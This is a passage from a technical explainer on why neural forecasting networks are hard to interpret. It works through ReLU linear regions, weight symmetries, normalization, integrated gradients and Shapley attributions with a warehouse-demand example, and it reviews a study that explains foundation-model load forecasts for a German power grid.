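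More inputs raise the limit much faster. For n hidden units and k inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives this limit as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k). If the planner supplies the last 14 days instead of two lags, 64 units allow about 65 trillion regions.

Adding layers has a similar effect, because each new layer can divide every region left by the one before. For two inputs and d layers of w units, *A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021) derives an upper bound of w²ᵈ regions. (ReLU is the function that replaces negative sums with zero.) With 64 units per layer, the bound is about 17 million regions for two layers and 69 billion for three. The bound is loose, since for one layer it gives 4,096, almost twice the true maximum.

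These figures are all maxima, and they can make a network sound more complicated than it is in use. A year of one-day forecasts for the warehouse can use at most 365 regions. The regions are also not independent, because a network with two inputs and 64 units has only 257 learned numbers, which determine the rule in all 2,081 regions. An analyst could list the coefficients that apply on each day, and methods covered later do something similar, but a list of 365 daily rules would be too long to be a useful summary.

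Counting the regions of a particular network is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast solution. The difficulty comes with many inputs, since the regions of a two-input network are easy to count. The paper also shows that, for one hidden layer, a fast algorithm can determine whether there is more than one region, which is useful to an analyst who suspects that a network is just a linear rule.

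### Why a single weight means little

An analyst might try to read the network one weight at a time, taking the 0.6 as the importance of the sum unit. But it is possible to change that number without changing any forecast. For any positive α,

max(0, αz) = α × max(0, z)

so the sum unit could just as well be max(0, 10a + 10b) with an output weight of 0.06. On the day with 110 and 96, this unit equals 60 instead of 6 and still contributes 3.6 to the forecast.

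The order of the hidden units is arbitrary too, because the network sums their contributions and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives equations for both reordering and rescaling. Sixty-four hidden units have about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so "neuron 17" in one trained network need not correspond to neuron 17 in another. Reordering leaves the network's output unchanged whatever nonlinear function it uses. Rescaling works for ReLU but not for the smooth S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out.

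*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes further changes of this kind. One can add a unit with an output weight of zero, which has no effect on the forecast, or replace a unit with two copies that each have half its output weight. Splitting the warehouse network's sum unit this way would produce two units with output weights of 0.3, and an analyst who judged importance by output weight would rate each copy half as important as the original.

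These changes matter less to an analyst who multiplies the weights along each path from input to forecast. For the path from yesterday through the sum unit, the product is 0.6 both before the rescaling (1 × 0.6) and after it (10 × 0.06). Two older formulas for the importance of inputs, Garson's and Olden's, use such products, but they disagree about the warehouse network. Garson's takes absolute values, and because every incoming weight is 1 or −1, it rates the two lags as equally important. Olden's keeps the signs and adds up the paths, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for yesterday and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for last week. Olden's figures are right for the day with 110 and 96 but wrong for the other three days in the table. On those three days, the two lags have weights of equal size, as Garson's formula implies, but the formula doesn't show that last week's weight is sometimes negative.

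The same thing happens with real data. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021) applied both formulas to a network with 55 hidden neurons that predicted radon levels in an underground laboratory from the previous 12 weeks. Both ranked the most recent week as most important, but they differed on how quickly importance fell for older weeks. The formulas ignore which units output zero on a given day, so they can't describe a rule that changes from one range of inputs to another.

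### Different random starts

Training begins from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different final weights. Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022), in *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, show this with about the simplest network possible, with one input and two sigmoid neurons, one hidden and one output. The data follow the rule "output equals input plus noise". They fitted the network from two random starts with the same software, and once more with their own training algorithm. The last two columns below are calculated from the weights and constants they report, with inputs and outputs scaled to run from 0 to 1.

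| Fit | Input weight | Output weight | MSE | Forecast at lowest input | Forecast at middle input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start A | 5.654 | 3.144 | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Random start B | −4.156 | −5.146 | 0.894 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Own algorithm | 1.715 | 42.696 | 0.890 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The three fits have errors within about 1% of each other, even though their weights look unrelated. With a sigmoid, flipping the signs of both weights and adjusting the constants leaves the function unchanged, so the minus signs in the second row are uninformative. The functions themselves differ slightly at the edge of the range, where few observations constrain them, but agree in the middle, where most of the data lie.

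For larger networks, the error also tends to vary little from one random start to another. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) trained a patch-based transformer from five random seeds. On ETTh1, a dataset of electricity transformer temperatures, its MSE 96 steps ahead was 0.385 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But models with equal errors can make different forecasts. Suppose demand is 106 on both Monday and Tuesday. If one model forecasts a rise from 104 to 108 and another forecasts a fall from 108 to 104, both have a squared error of 4 each day.

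In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets, with ten random seeds and various settings, and kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best. For one week of Bitcoin prices, 75 of the 173 remaining models predicted a rise and 98 a fall. For electricity demand in Queensland, 165 models put the next day's peak in the evening and 167 put it on the following morning, a difference that would lead a grid operator to prepare quite differently.

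The models in the pool differ in architecture and settings as well as random seed, so random starts are not the only cause of this disagreement. Disagreement also depends on the data. On average across the datasets, about 20% of models disagreed with the majority about whether the series would rise or fall at the next step. The share was 8% for US macroeconomic series and 41% for exchange rates, which are close to a random walk. When a series has little predictable structure, many forecasts are about equally good, and the direction of a tiny predicted change hardly matters.

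*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) varied only the random seed, and the forecasts for the same monthly series changed. Occasionally, a seed produced large errors. Echo state networks are an extreme case, however, because their recurrent weights stay at their random starting values and training adjusts only the output step.

Many different models can be about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) argues that an explanation of one such model may describe the model correctly and still be only one of several conflicting accounts of the data. Noise makes this worse because it obscures the differences in error that would otherwise distinguish the models.

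The effect can also help people who want readable models, because if many models do equally well, one of them may be simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) claims that this holds for most problems with noisy outcomes and tabular data. There is less reason to expect it in forecasting, because statistical models perform far worse than pretrained ones on forecasting benchmarks.

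Still, Wildi and Hadji Misheva found a case where it worked. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to predict Bitcoin's daily return from the last six returns, and repeated the training from 100 random starts. The individual networks differed a lot in how they weighted the inputs. Averaged over all 100, the forecast was close to

0.0015 + 0.065 × (sum of the last six returns)

Each network had 801 learned numbers, but a rule with just two numbers was enough to describe the networks' average forecast. The rule does not explain the forecast of any single network. Daily Bitcoin returns also contain very little that a model could learn, so the same exercise with electricity demand would probably produce a more complicated rule.

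### Lags that move together

Correlated lags blur a network's rule just as they blur the coefficients of a linear one. Suppose that in the warehouse's history yesterday's deviation always equalled last week's. The difference unit would then have been zero on every day, and the sum unit would have been twice yesterday's deviation or zero. These three rules would have fitted the past equally well:

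- the two-unit network
- 100 + 1.2 × max(0, a), which ignores last week
- 100 + 1.2 × max(0, b), which ignores yesterday

When both days are 10 above the mean, all three forecast 112. When yesterday's figure is 110 units and last week's is 96, they forecast 106.4, 112 and 100. The planner could not have known from the history which to trust. *Not all solutions are created equal* states more generally that changing a network's input weights by any amount in a direction in which the data never vary leaves its outputs on those data unchanged.

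When lags are strongly correlated but not identical, details of the training method may determine which one appears important. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) illustrates this with two kinds of linear regression. The lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of coefficients, gives all the importance to one of two interchangeable inputs. Ridge regression, which penalizes their squares, divides it equally between them. A planner comparing the two printouts would see different importances for the same warehouse, caused only by the choice of penalty.

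In an ordinary regression printout, large standard errors show that the coefficients are uncertain. A neural network normally gives no such sign. This matters because, as *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) notes, people often want the relevance of each lag in order to understand the series itself. A large weight on the seven-day lag may not reflect a weekly cycle, because a differently trained network might have put that weight on the previous day's value.

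### What forecasting architectures add

The causes described so far apply to almost any neural network. Forecasting networks also have components that improve accuracy or save computation but add steps between a past value and the forecast.

A recurrent network squeezes the whole past into a hidden state of fixed size. In a very small example, the state is a single number:

new state = max(0, 0.5 × old state + today's deviation)

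If the state starts at zero, a surge of 20 units followed by an average day leaves it at 10, and so does an average day followed by a surge of 10. The network makes the same forecast after both histories, and an analyst can't tell from the state which one occurred. If the surge of 20 is instead followed by a day 10 below the mean, the state is max(0, 10 − 10) = 0, and the surge has no further influence on any forecast. The effect of an old value therefore depends on all the values that came after it.

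Like a hidden state, the level in exponential smoothing compresses the past, but the effect of an old value on the level doesn't depend on later values. Hidden states also generally lack a clear meaning, as De Felice and colleagues point out, because training normally ties only the output to a named quantity.

Many forecasting networks also rescale each input window. The usual method is reversible instance normalization (RevIN), which subtracts the window's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, runs the network f, and then undoes the scaling:

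forecast = μ + σ × f((window − μ)/σ)

A window of 90, 100 and 110 units has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the network receives −1, 0 and 1. If it returns 1.5, the forecast is 115. Sales of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 units also become −1, 0 and 1, so the same output gives a forecast of 1,150. This lets one network forecast sales for products with very different sales volumes.

The scaling steps are part of the forecasting rule, however, and an analyst who examines only f will miss them. Suppose f is broken and returns 1.5 for every input. No lag affects its output, but the forecast still depends on all three days through μ and σ. If the values for those days are 90, 100 and 110, a small increase on the latest day raises the forecast by about 1.08 times the increase, while the same increase on the earliest day lowers it by about 0.42 times the increase.

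RevIN also discards information that may matter. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, give the example of a signal that saturates. If the warehouse can ship at most 112 units a day, 115 cannot follow 90, 100 and 110, but 85 can follow 60, 70 and 80. RevIN turns both sequences into −1, 0 and 1, so the network cannot tell them apart.

The gain in accuracy can be large enough to justify this. Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST to forecast a day of electricity use from the previous week, and tested it on new customers and new dates. Normalizing with one mean and standard deviation for all the training data gave an MSE of 23.55, while RevIN gave 0.93. On road traffic, RevIN did somewhat worse, 7.30 against 6.51. They also found that the extra learned scale and shift in the original version of RevIN made practically no difference,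 so developers could leave them out and have slightly less to explain.

Grouping days into patches makes it harder to see which days a transformer is using. If it groups the warehouse's demand into seven-day patches, it first turns each patch into a list of numbers, each a weighted sum of all seven values. This doesn't necessarily lose information, because the list is often longer than the patch, but attention then operates on whole weeks. A large attention weight on last week's patch could reflect last Monday's demand, the week's total or its trend, and the analyst would have to examine the weighted sums to find out which.

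Finally, developers often train one network, called a global model, on thousands of series at once, whereas a local model fits only one series. A thousand local versions of the warehouse's linear rule would have 3,000 coefficients, three for each product. A global network might have fewer in total, but none would belong to a particular product, so a planner couldn't look up how strongly one item's sales depend on last week's sales.

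A model that shares weights across products can still treat them differently. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) cites a proof by Montero-Manso and Hyndman that, for any given set of series, some global model can match the forecasts of any collection of local ones. A neural network can treat two products differently because it applies different lag weights to them when their recent sales fall in different linear regions. Sharing alone does not make a model opaque, since a single linear autoregression fitted to all the products is as readable as one fitted to a single product, although it uses the same lag weights for every product.

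### Forecasting without fitted parameters

Time-series foundation models share weights more widely, using the same ones even for series that were not in their training data. The model computes anything it infers about such a series during the forward pass, the single run of calculations from input to forecast.

A short formula shows how a model can adapt to a series without fitting anything in advance. Suppose a model receives deviations from the mean, y₁ to yₙ, and computes

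r = Σ yₜyₜ₋₁ / Σ yₜ₋₁²

forecast deviation = r × yₙ

The formula has no adjustable parameters, but it behaves like an autoregression whose coefficient, r, is fitted to each new series. For the history 16, 8, 4, r is (128 + 32)/(256 + 64) = 0.5, so the forecast for the next deviation is 2. For 16, −8, 4, r is −0.5 and the forecast is −2, even though the latest value is again 4. A user would receive only the forecast, since the coefficient is an intermediate value that is lost unless someone records it.

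The past values together now determine the rule, and the latest one is also its input. If the history were 8, 8, 4 instead of 16, 8, 4, r would rise to 0.75 and the forecast deviation to 3. The model would still use only a one-day lag, but the older value would have changed the estimate of its coefficient. An analyst who saw only that lowering the oldest value raised the forecast might wrongly conclude that the model uses a three-day lag with a negative weight.

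Real foundation models may not work this simply. Attention can compare pairs of positions, which is the sort of operation this formula needs, but finding out whether a given model estimates anything like r requires experiments on its hidden states. With a foundation model, the planner loses the fitted numbers that a statistical model provides. Under the linear rule, the planner could lower the constant after losing a customer. A foundation model has no such constant for this warehouse, but the planner could edit the history, supply a covariate if the model accepts one, or wait for new data to show the change.

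The choice of input history is also, in a sense, part of the model. The same weights can produce different forecasts when given ninety days of demand instead of two years. Albini and colleagues ask whether different choices of context and covariates should count as competing models, as different random seeds do.

### Secrecy

Secrecy, as with TimeGPT, is a separate problem and has a different remedy. If a vendor hid the warehouse's linear rule behind a paid service, customers who could submit any inputs they liked could recover it from three forecasts. The service would return 20 with both lags set to zero, 70 with yesterday set to 100 and last week to zero, and 50 with those two inputs swapped. The coefficients are therefore 0.5 for yesterday and 0.3 for last week.

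*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that it is often possible to reconstruct a ReLU network from its outputs, up to the order and scaling of its neurons. The method applies to plain, fully connected networks, which are much simpler than modern foundation models. Even a customer who reconstructed a forecasting model this way would still lack a readable rule, because they would have only the weights, which users of open models such as Chronos-2 already have.

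## Dividing a forecast among its inputs

An attribution divides one forecast into amounts credited to individual inputs, such as how much yesterday's demand raised the forecast and how much last week's lowered it. These amounts are easy to calculate for the linear rule, 20 + 0.5 × yesterday + 0.3 × same day last week. Suppose demand was 110 yesterday and 90 on the same day last week, and the mean is 100. Yesterday's demand was 10 above the mean, which adds 5 to the forecast, and last week's was 10 below it, which subtracts 3. The two amounts sum to 2, the difference between the forecast of 102 and the mean.

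Even this calculation depends on a reference input, the neutral input against which an attribution measures each real one. Here the reference is 100 units on both days. If it were zero units on both days, yesterday would contribute 55 and last week 27. These add up to 82, the difference between the forecast of 102 and the 20 that the rule forecasts when both lags are zero. The linear rule has one coefficient for each lag, but the two-unit network has four pairs of weights, so an attribution method has to pick one pair or combine several.

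### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest choice is to use the weights that apply on the day itself. These weights are the gradient, the rate at which the forecast changes with each input. On the day when the inputs are 110 units for yesterday and 96 for last week, they deviate from the mean by 10 and −4, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying each deviation by its weight gives 8.0 for yesterday and −1.6 for last week, which sum to 6.4, the amount by which the forecast exceeds the mean.

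The products don't always add up to the change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 higher than at the reference of x = 0, but the slope is zero, so x gets no credit. A forecast that levels off at the warehouse's capacity would have the same problem on the busiest days.

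Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the reference to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the forecast, x is the real input, x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, so x receives the full credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

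For the warehouse, the points on the line are (10α, −4α). The sum unit receives 10α − 4α = 6α and the difference unit 10α + 4α = 14α. Both are positive all the way, so the slopes stay at 0.8 and 0.4:

- yesterday: 10 × 0.8 = 8.0
- last week: −4 × 0.4 = −1.6

The total has to be 6.4, the difference between f(x) and f(x′). Over each tiny step along the line, the forecast changes by the sum of each input's slope times the change in that input, and these changes add up to the full 6.4. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and the researchers found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off.

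Integrated gradients depend only on the function that the network computes. Rescaling a hidden unit or splitting it in two changes nothing here.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Lundberg and Lee popularized their use for explaining models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP. The method starts with every input at its reference value, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and credits each input with the change it causes in the forecast. Since that change can depend on the order of the switches, the method averages it over all possible orders.

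With two inputs, the network has to run on four combinations:

| Inputs at their real values | Sum unit | Difference unit | Forecast minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yesterday only (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 8.0 |
| last week only (0, −4) | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| both (10, −4) | 6 | 14 | 6.4 |

If yesterday goes first, it adds 8.0, and last week then changes the forecast by 6.4 − 8.0 = −1.6. If last week goes first, it adds 0.8, and yesterday then adds 6.4 − 0.8 = 5.6. The averages are

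- yesterday: (8.0 + 5.6)/2 = 6.8
- last week: (−1.6 + 0.8)/2 = −0.4

They sum to 6.4 because in either order the changes lead from the reference forecast to the real one. For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S have their real values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

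Shapley values and integrated gradients therefore give the same total, 6.4, but divide it differently. Both split the difference unit's contribution of 2.8 into 2.0 for yesterday and 0.8 for last week, so they differ only on the sum unit's 3.6. Integrated gradients split it into 6.0 and −2.4, while Shapley values split it into 4.8 and −1.2. Last week's shortfall lowers the sum unit's contribution by 2.4 if yesterday's surge is already in place. Without the surge it has no effect, because the unit is at zero and cannot go lower. Shapley values average these two cases. Along the straight line that integrated gradients follow, the surge always outweighs the shortfall, so the shortfall counts in full.

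The gap between the two methods can be much wider. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, as when a shop's sales are the smaller of its stock and its customers' demand. If stock is 1, demand is 3 and the reference is zero for both, integrated gradients credit all the sales to stock, because stock is smaller than demand at every point on the line. Shapley values credit half to each, because sales are zero if either input is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

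Mathematical arguments don't settle the choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients, because each is the only method that meets its own list of requirements. Shapley values are the only division that sums to the total, treats interchangeable inputs alike, gives nothing to an input that never affects the forecast, and, when two models are added together, gives each input the sum of its shares in the two models. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes integrated gradients as the analogue of another rule from economics, the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs.

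### Choosing the reference

The planner might ask why the forecast of 106.4 is lower than it would have been after two days at 110. The reference is then (10, 10), for which the network forecasts 112. Yesterday's figure is the same in both cases, so both methods attribute none of the difference to it and all of the −5.6 to last week's figure. When the reference is the mean, yesterday's figure accounts for more than the whole rise. Both results are correct, but a planner who sees the numbers without their references could easily think they contradict each other.

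Some inputs have no neutral value to use as a reference. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that if the reference for a holiday flag is "no holiday", the flag gets zero credit on every ordinary day. The day of the week is harder to handle, because a reference of seven Mondays in a row is impossible and no real sequence of weekdays is more neutral than another.

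Instead of using a single reference, many SHAP programs draw the missing values from past data and average the forecasts. They usually ignore the inputs that are present when drawing these values. The alternative is to draw values that fit those inputs. If demand yesterday and last week are usually close, a crude version of this fills in a missing lag with the other lag's value. When only yesterday's demand is known, the forecast is the one for (10, 10), which is 12 above the mean. When only last week's is known, it is the one for (−4, −4), which equals the mean. The Shapley values become 9.2 for yesterday and −2.8 for last week.

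| Method | Reference or replacement | Yesterday | Last week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 100 on both days | 8.0 | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| Shapley values | 100 on both days | 6.8 | −0.4 | 6.4 |
| Shapley values | the other lag's value | 9.2 | −2.8 | 6.4 |
| Either method | 110 on both days | 0 | −5.6 | −5.6 |

Fitting the replacement to the other inputs keeps the series realistic, but it can credit an input that the model never uses. For example, the rule 100 + 1.2 × max(0, a), where a is yesterday's deviation, does not use last week's demand. But if both lags are 110 and the analyst fills in a missing value for yesterday from last week's figure, each lag gets 6 of the 12 units. Researchers would call this split true to the data, because last week's demand does carry information about today's, but not true to the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature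 Attribution*, note that the two kinds of explanation coincide only when the inputs are independent of one another, which lags of the same series rarely are. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference along with the result.

### Long histories

Dividing a forecast between two lags takes four runs of the model. Two weeks of daily lags take 2¹⁴ = 16,384 runs, and a week of hourly values would take about 4 × 10⁵⁰. Every practical method therefore either samples some of the orders or treats groups of values as single inputs.

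*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) saves time by treating the oldest events in a sequence as one input. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues built it for a recurrent network that detects bank fraud from a client's past events. Earlier uses of SHAP on such networks often changed only the latest event and so ignored everything already in the hidden state. TimeSHAP changes events anywhere in the sequence, replacing them with averages from the training data. To choose which events to group, it cuts the sequence into an older and a newer part, computes the Shapley values of the two parts from four runs, and moves the cut back until the older part's value is negligible. For the accounts that the network flagged, this left about a tenth of the sequence to explain event by event. The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average.

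This works when old values hardly matter, but Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues argue in *WindowSHAP* that in some series they do matter. In retail, for instance, the same week last year may be one of the most useful inputs. TimeSHAP would still account for that week, because the older part's value would stay above the threshold, but the cut would fall a year back and leave hundreds of days to explain separately.

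WindowSHAP groups neighbouring values into windows throughout the series. Nayebi and colleagues tested it on networks that classify hospital patients. With 120 hourly values, grouping them in tens cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method. One version starts with a single window and repeatedly halves any window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold, which gives more detail about the parts of the series that receive the most credit. However, if the effects of a busy day and a quiet day in the same window cancel out, the window's Shapley value would be small and the method would not split it.

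Grouping inputs also makes the credit easier to read. Neighbouring values carry much of the same information, and Nayebi and colleagues observe that Shapley values then spread the credit over many inputs in amounts too small to interpret. Removing one value at a time to see how the forecast changes does not solve this. Suppose a model forecasts the larger of two lags' deviations, and both are 10. Removing either lag leaves the forecast unchanged, so each appears to contribute nothing, although removing both would lower the forecast by 10. Shapley values give 5 to each.

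*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) measured this effect with two noisy copies of one signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing one at a time accounted for only 50% of the pair's joint worth. Shapley values computed for each variable at each time step accounted for 104%, but treating each variable's whole history as one input gave the pair more than three times its joint worth. Both sets of Shapley values added up to the correct total across all inputs, but the share assigned to any part of the input depends on how the analyst divides it.

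A method can also form its groups from the data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) puts variables that depend on each other into one group and cuts each group's history where its behaviour changes. Kim and Park report that this ran 3.4 times as fast as TimeSHAP on power-system forecasts. Zhao and colleagues found it the slowest method in a comparison on artificial data, at 64 seconds against 0.5 for their own method, because forming the groups took longer than computing the groups' values. It also failed to separate two signals that they had planted in different variables at different lags.

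### Series that could not occur

Replacing some values and keeping others can produce a series that no warehouse would record. If one day in mid-December shows 100 units while the days around it show 180, the network may treat the drop as a stock shortage. Hertel and colleagues list worse cases from electricity data, such as 30°C in winter, or a calendar in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight. A network that was not trained on such inputs can produce almost any forecast, and the attribution averages those forecasts with the sensible ones.

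SHAPformer is a transformer that can forecast with some of its inputs missing. When a group of inputs is absent, the network sets the attention weights on it to zero, so it needs no substitute values. Each group is missing half the time during training, so the network learns to forecast without it. Explaining a week-long SHAPformer forecast of real electricity load took 0.6 seconds, using all 8,192 subsets of 13 input groups (seven days of past load and six covariates). A standard sampling method took 484 seconds to produce an approximate explanation for an ordinary transformer. SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1% larger than the ordinary transformer's, and training took several times as long.

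SHAPformer can explain only its own forecasts, so an analyst who already uses another forecasting model would have to switch to SHAPformer. Training with missing inputs also changes what the network learns. If two inputs carry the same information, SHAPformer has to learn to use either one, while an ordinary network may rely on just one.

### One explanation for each step ahead

A seven-day forecast needs seven attributions, one for each day. Under the linear rule, for example, the effect of a surge yesterday fades over the first six days and rises again on the seventh because of the weekly lag. An average over the horizon would hide this pattern. The separate attributions take little extra computation when the model forecasts all the days at once, since each run on a subset of inputs produces a value for every day.

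TempShap computes a separate value for every variable, time step and day of the horizon. It samples random orders of the inputs and follows each one both forwards and backwards. For a linear forecaster such as DLinear, one forward and backward pair gives the exact values. On real data with other networks, the values took many more pairs to settle, and for a transformer that forecast exchange rates, their distribution over time was still uncertain after 32 pairs.

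Unlike the methods above, TempShap normally divides the reduction in squared error, which requires the actual outcome. Suppose demand turns out to be 110. The reference forecast of 100 has a squared error of 100, and the network's forecast of 106.4 has one of 12.96. The reduction is 87.04, of which yesterday's demand gets 83.84 and last week's gets 3.2. Last week's figure lowered a forecast that was already too low, and its share of the forecast is −0.4. It still gets a positive share of the error reduction because on its own it would have moved the forecast slightly towards 110. These shares may be useful to an analyst reviewing past errors, but they are not available to a planner who has to place an order before demand is known.

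### Two foundation models on a German power grid

Foundation models offer another way to leave inputs out, because they accept histories of different lengths and different sets of covariates. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used this flexibility to explain two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as filling in a table. The study, like the SHAPformer study, took place at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The models forecast the next 24 hours of load for TransnetBW, the transmission operator in the state of Baden-Württemberg, where load peaks at about 14 gigawatts.

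The researchers divided the inputs into seven groups. Four were periods of past load: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older. The other three were covariates: temperature, sunlight, and a flag for Sundays and public holidays. Seven groups have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, few enough to run the model on every one. To leave out the oldest load, the researchers shortened the history. To leave out a more recent period, they marked its values as missing for Chronos-2 and deleted its rows for TabPFN-TS. To leave out a covariate, they withheld it. They didn't need to sample replacement values from other dates. When all seven groups were absent, they used the mean load over roughly the past year as the forecast, so the seven contributions sum to the difference between the forecast and that mean. One explanation took 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and about 6 minutes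 for TabPFN-TS.

The test year ran from October 2024 to September 2025. For comparison, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on local data and used a simple rule that repeats the values from the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday/holiday).

| Model | Mean absolute error (MW) | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 325.9 | 5.24 |
| Transformer, 1 year of local training data | 213.4 | 3.32 |
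| Transformer, 8.75 years of local training data | 150.2 | 2.34 |
| TabPFN-TS, past load only | 238.1 | 3.74 |
| TabPFN-TS with covariates | 163.2 | 2.55 |
| Chronos-2, past load only | 214.0 | 3.40 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 156.2 | 2.44 |

Chronos-2 came within 4% of the transformer trained on almost nine years of data and clearly outperformed the one trained on a single year. All these errors are somewhat lower than they would be in practice, because the researchers supplied the actual weather rather than weather forecasts.

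To see which inputs mattered over the whole year, they added up the absolute contributions of each group:

| Input group | Chronos-2 (%) | TabPFN-TS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Load more than four weeks old | 23.6 | 29.2 |
| Load two to four weeks old | 23.4 | 18.7 |
| Load two to seven days old | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Load on the last day | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| Holiday flag | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Temperature | 3.6 | 3.8 |
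| Sunlight | 2.7 | 2.7 |

An input's share of a forecast does not measure how much that input improves accuracy. The covariates account for 11% of Chronos-2's total, but supplying them cut its error by 27%. The shares divide the distance between a forecast and the mean load, and most of that distance is the ordinary daily rise and fall, which the model can take from past load. The covariates matter on particular days, when the weather changes or a holiday falls nearby, and a model without them goes wrong on those days.

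The nearly equal shares of the four load periods are also easy to misread. Each period is the first load data the model receives in a quarter of all orders, and it then gets the credit for information about the overall level and the daily curve, most of which any of the four could probably provide. The last day's 22% share therefore doesn't mean that the forecast would be 22% worse without it.

The covariates mostly shifted the forecast in the direction an energy analyst would expect. On days below 15°C, a rise in temperature from the day before lowered the forecast and a fall raised it, which fits electric heating. More sunlight than the day before lowered the forecast almost in proportion. Hertel and colleagues attribute this to rooftop solar panels, which reduce the power that households draw from the grid. The holiday flag lowered forecasts for public holidays and raised them for the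 workday afterwards, with larger effects by day than by night.

TabPFN-TS relied on the flag for ordinary Sundays and Mondays, but Chronos-2 hardly used it on those days, apparently because it had already detected the weekly cycle in the past load. A mistake in the calendar file would therefore probably harm TabPFN-TS's forecasts for a normal weekend more than Chronos-2's.

The explanations also helped to diagnose an error. January 6 is a public holiday in Baden-Württemberg, and in 2025 both models forecast the following day poorly. For Chronos-2, the holiday flag correctly raised the forecast for January 7, but the low load of the day before pulled it down too far. The forecast for January 8 was more accurate because the preceding day was a normal workday. Both models were also inaccurate on several other days close to public holidays, and the researchers suggest adding covariates for long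 weekends and school holidays.

### Agreement with domain knowledge

Hertel and colleagues conclude from these patterns that foundation models can be transparent and reliable tools for energy forecasting. The plots do help to check a model for faults. If either model had raised its forecasts for public holidays, the plots would probably have shown it, and an operator would have had good reason not to use the model. But "transparent" goes too far, because seven contributions per hour don't give anyone a rule for predicting the next forecast.

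An analyst can also easily find a reason for a pattern after seeing it. In the study's main text, sunlight lowers the load because of solar panels. In an appendix, the contributions of sunlight peak in summer because sunny days increase the need for cooling, which would raise the load. Both effects exist and may dominate at different times, but because they are opposite, almost any result for sunlight would have agreed with domain knowledge. The holiday pattern is better evidence because an analyst would have predicted its direction in advance and has no ready explanation for the reverse.

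A plausible contribution also does not establish a cause. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen reference and become causal only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state. Cold days in Baden-Württemberg are also dark and fall in the heating season, so a model could use temperature partly as a sign of the time of year and still produce the expected plot.

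The SHAPformer study included a stricter test, on artificial data whose true rule the researchers knew. SHAPformer's attributions matched the correct ones closely but understated the effect of the month. As the researchers acknowledge, the correct attributions were themselves SHAP values, calculated from the process that generated the data, so the test does not check whether Shapley values are the right way to divide a forecast. On real load data, SHAPformer's explanations gave most weight to past load, while those for the ordinary transformer emphasized the hour and the day of the week. Hertel and colleagues interpret this as a difference between two models of similar accuracy, but they explained each model with a different method, which may account for some of the difference.

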